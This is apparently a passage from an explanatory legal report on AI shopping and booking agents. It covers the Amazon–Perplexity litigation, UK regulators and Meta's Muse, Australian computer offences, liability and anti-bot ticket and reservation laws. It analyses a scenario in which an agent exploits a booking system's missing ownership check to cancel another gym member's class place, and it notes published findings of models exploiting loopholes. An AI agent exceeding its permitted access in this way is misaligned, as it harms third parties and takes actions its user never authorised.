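| By 17 March | Appeals court | Ban on hold during the appeal |
| 4 August | Appeals court | Ban cancelled |
| 10 September | Appeals court | August ruling left in place |
| By 1 December | District court | Amended complaint trimmed, iPhone and iPad claims continue |

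### Whether platforms are protecting their own sales

Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising income. In a response quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it said AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertisements Amazon shows shoppers. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, such as Buy For Me, which lets users shop across brands inside Amazon's app, and Rufus, which recommends items and manages carts (Insurance Journal, 2025). If Amazon excludes rival agents, its customers may have to use Amazon's or shop without one.

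Amazon replies that a business should be able to decide who takes orders for it. It blocked Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of the store.

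The complaint about login details is a reasonable security concern, although Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. The complaint about personalisation partly supports Perplexity's argument, because Amazon uses those pages to influence what people buy. In August, the appeals judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. In its declarations, Amazon claimed that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of its expert's examples of security risks involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

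The judges also said that an injunction would reduce consumer choice, but they weren't applying antitrust law. American antitrust law usually lets a company choose whom it deals with, and courts have made only narrow exceptions for firms with monopoly power. An agent company challenging its exclusion under that law would therefore need to show much more than that the platform had a commercial motive.

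The argument is weaker for scarce places than for ordinary shopping. A restaurant that fills every table with or without agents has less reason to fear for its sales and more reason to worry about crowding. But the booking platform may still want to decide which agents get through. Resy may favour ChatGPT and Claude over other agents for the reasons it gives, security and load, or because their connections come with better commercial terms. Its stated reasons would be more convincing if it offered the same access to any agent that accepted the same limits.

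### What British regulators obtained from Meta

British regulators began with the companies that make agents. On 16 November 2026, a group including the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote to ministers about personal agents. The regulators expect companies to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess a product when it changes, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

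The CMA spent several weeks talking to Meta before Muse's British launch. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reported that Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer and the CMA now had to examine how Muse works in practice. This consumer protection work did not decide whether shops may refuse Muse.

The ICO obtained a commitment to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. ICO chief executive Paul Arnold said in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public includes people who write to a Muse user and whose messages the agent reads. But the scheme may do little for a stranger who loses a restaurant table to Muse, because she has usually lost no personal data.

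Meta's safeguards have a similar gap, because a user can let Muse do some tasks other than purchases without asking each time, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Muse also keeps a full record of its actions and of each permission the user has approved. That record could be important evidence if someone later has to prove what the user knew.

### The user and the Australian Criminal Code

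Under the August ruling, the user is the person who enters the shop's computers, which raises the question of whether she must also answer for what the agent does there. If an agent cancels a stranger's place in a Melbourne gym class, the main federal offences that could apply are in Part 10.7 of Australia's Criminal Code. Victoria has similar state offences.

Under section 478.1, a person commits an offence if she intentionally causes access to restricted data, or a change to it, that she knows is unauthorised. Restricted data is data held in a computer behind an access control system, such as a login. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 477.2 covers a person who causes a change to data that she knows is unauthorised and is reckless about whether it impairs access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. The maximum sentence for that offence is ten years.

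An agent that cancels another member's place changes a record. The change is unauthorised if the person who causes it isn't entitled to do so, so the gym's missing ownership check doesn't make it lawful. Under the Code, a person causes a change if her conduct contributes substantially to it. A user who sends an agent to work on a waitlist may meet that test even though she never changes the record herself.

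Knowledge is much harder to prove. Under the Code, a person knows something only if she is aware of it, so carelessness or a vague suspicion isn't enough. An agent can't be prosecuted, and if it discovers that the server has no checks, its user isn't automatically treated as knowing that. Bird says he learned of the cancellation after it had happened and told the agent to reverse it. If that is true, prosecutors would struggle to prove that he intended the cancellation or knew it was unauthorised.

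The legal position changes once the agent has told its user about the flaw. The table shows how section 478.1 would probably apply to what she does next. It is an interpretation of the statute, because no court has ruled on these facts.

| What the user does next | Likely position under section 478.1 |
|---|---|
| Tries to reverse the change and tells the gym | No offence, because she learned of the first cancellation too late |
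| Says nothing and keeps her better place | Probably no offence, because keeping a benefit doesn't access or change data |
| Tells the agent to cancel the next person's place | An offence if the agent does it, because she now has both knowledge and intention |
| Leaves the agent running, aware that it will cancel more places | Arguable, depending on whether a court treats this as intending the later changes |

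A user who silently keeps the place may therefore avoid criminal liability even though she knows that someone else lost out. Her silence could still count against her if the agent cancels another place the following week, because the earlier message is good evidence that she knew what it might do. The gym can also take the place back and, if its terms allow, suspend her membership.

The user probably knows about the seven-day limit because the gym shows it to her, so knowledge of the rule is easier to prove when a booking goes beyond it. But she is entitled to make bookings in her own name, and a court would have to decide whether a posted limit takes away that right for later dates. If every breach of a website's rules made access unauthorised, ordinary customers could become criminals by ignoring the small print. The American judges had the same worry about shoppers who used the Assistant.

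### The companies behind the agent

A company can commit these offences too, but prosecutors would have to prove that it was at fault. The makers of an agent may know that it sometimes breaks rules without knowing that it will cancel a particular member's place. A civil claim for negligence is more plausible. The member would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused her loss. Courts are cautious about such claims when the loss is purely financial.

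The harness's developer has some control over the result, because the harness decides which requests leave the user's computer. The case is stronger against a company such as Meta, which runs the harness itself and can watch for misconduct, than against a programmer who publishes free software and never learns who uses it. OpenClaw's users can change its settings, so its developer could argue that the user removed a safeguard. A disclaimer in the software's licence may protect the developer from the user's claims, but the gym member never agreed to it.

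The model's developer is less directly involved in the booking but may know more about the danger. Anthropic had already published results in which its models exploited loopholes, so it could not easily claim that such conduct was unforeseeable. It could still argue that the harness gave the model too much access and that the gym left the flaw open. A court might divide the blame among the developer, the maker of the harness and the gym.

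Companies have had little success in blaming their software for harm as if it were a separate wrongdoer. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. AB 316, a Californian law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. Neither settles the gym case, because the airline misinformed its own customer and AB 316 doesn't apply in Melbourne.

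### The platform with the flaw

The removed member's simplest complaint is against the gym, since she has a contract with it. Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill, and a booking system that lets any member cancel another's place may breach that requirement. The gym could then seek compensation from its software supplier under their contract. The gym is also the only party that can restore her booking without a lawsuit.

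The flaw doesn't excuse a user who knowingly exploits it, just as an unlocked door doesn't excuse a burglar. But if the user didn't know the flaw was being exploited, the gym and its supplier may be the only parties clearly at fault.

Few people would sue over one class. At $20 a class in the United States, 250 members would have to lose one within a year to reach the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, even if a lost class counted as loss under that law. Amazon could reach the threshold with the cost of its employees' time. The law therefore gives a large platform a practical way to sue over agents, while the people those agents displace depend mostly on a refund or a regulator.

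When a platform has an agreement with an agent company, the contract can settle some questions of access and liability in advance. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that lets an agent check an order's status but wants to assess a refund feature separately. A gym could likewise let an agent make bookings but require the company to get the gym's approval before an update lets the agent cancel them. The same contract could make the company pay for harm to other members.

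### Anti-bot laws and a table for two

Some laws specifically target the crowding that bots cause. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) makes it illegal to circumvent a security measure or other technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted purchasing limits or posted rules about the order of purchase. It also forbids anyone to sell tickets that they know, or should know, were obtained this way. The Act covers tickets to concerts, plays, sports and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

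The Act doesn't cover a personal agent that books one restaurant table, because a table isn't an event ticket. It doesn't cover booking a spot in a 20-place gym class either. It does cover concert tickets, but an agent buying two for its user breaks no rule if it stays within the posted limit and waits in the online queue.

The result changes if the agent gets around the queue or uses a second account to exceed the limit. Despite its name, the Act doesn't require a bot. It doesn't require resale either, so buying the tickets for personal use is no defence. By contrast, Britain's 2018 rules against using software to exceed ticket limits apply only when the buyer is seeking financial gain.

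The Act also treats posted rules differently from enforced ones. If a site posts a four-ticket limit but has no control to enforce it, an agent that buys six hasn't circumvented anything. An agent that checks for tickets every 0.4 seconds may also be within the law, provided it doesn't evade a rate limit or another control that protects the order of purchase.

Recent enforcement has concerned ticket resale. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, accusing it of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to exceed purchase limits. The next month, the FTC and several states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster had knowingly let brokers exceed its limits and then profited when they resold the tickets on its site. Both lawsuits involve large numbers of tickets, so they give little indication of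 how the FTC would treat a fan whose agent buys two.

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without an agreement with the restaurant. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000. Florida and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025. Lawmakers aimed these laws at resale marketplaces such as Appointment Trader.

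An agent that books one table for its own user doesn't list or sell anything, so New York's law probably doesn't apply to it, however often it checks Resy. It's less clear whether the law covers a subscription service such as Spot, because the law's definition of a reservation service includes websites and apps that arrange reservations for customers. A court would have to decide whether a company that charges a monthly fee to get someone a table is selling the reservation or only the work of looking for one.
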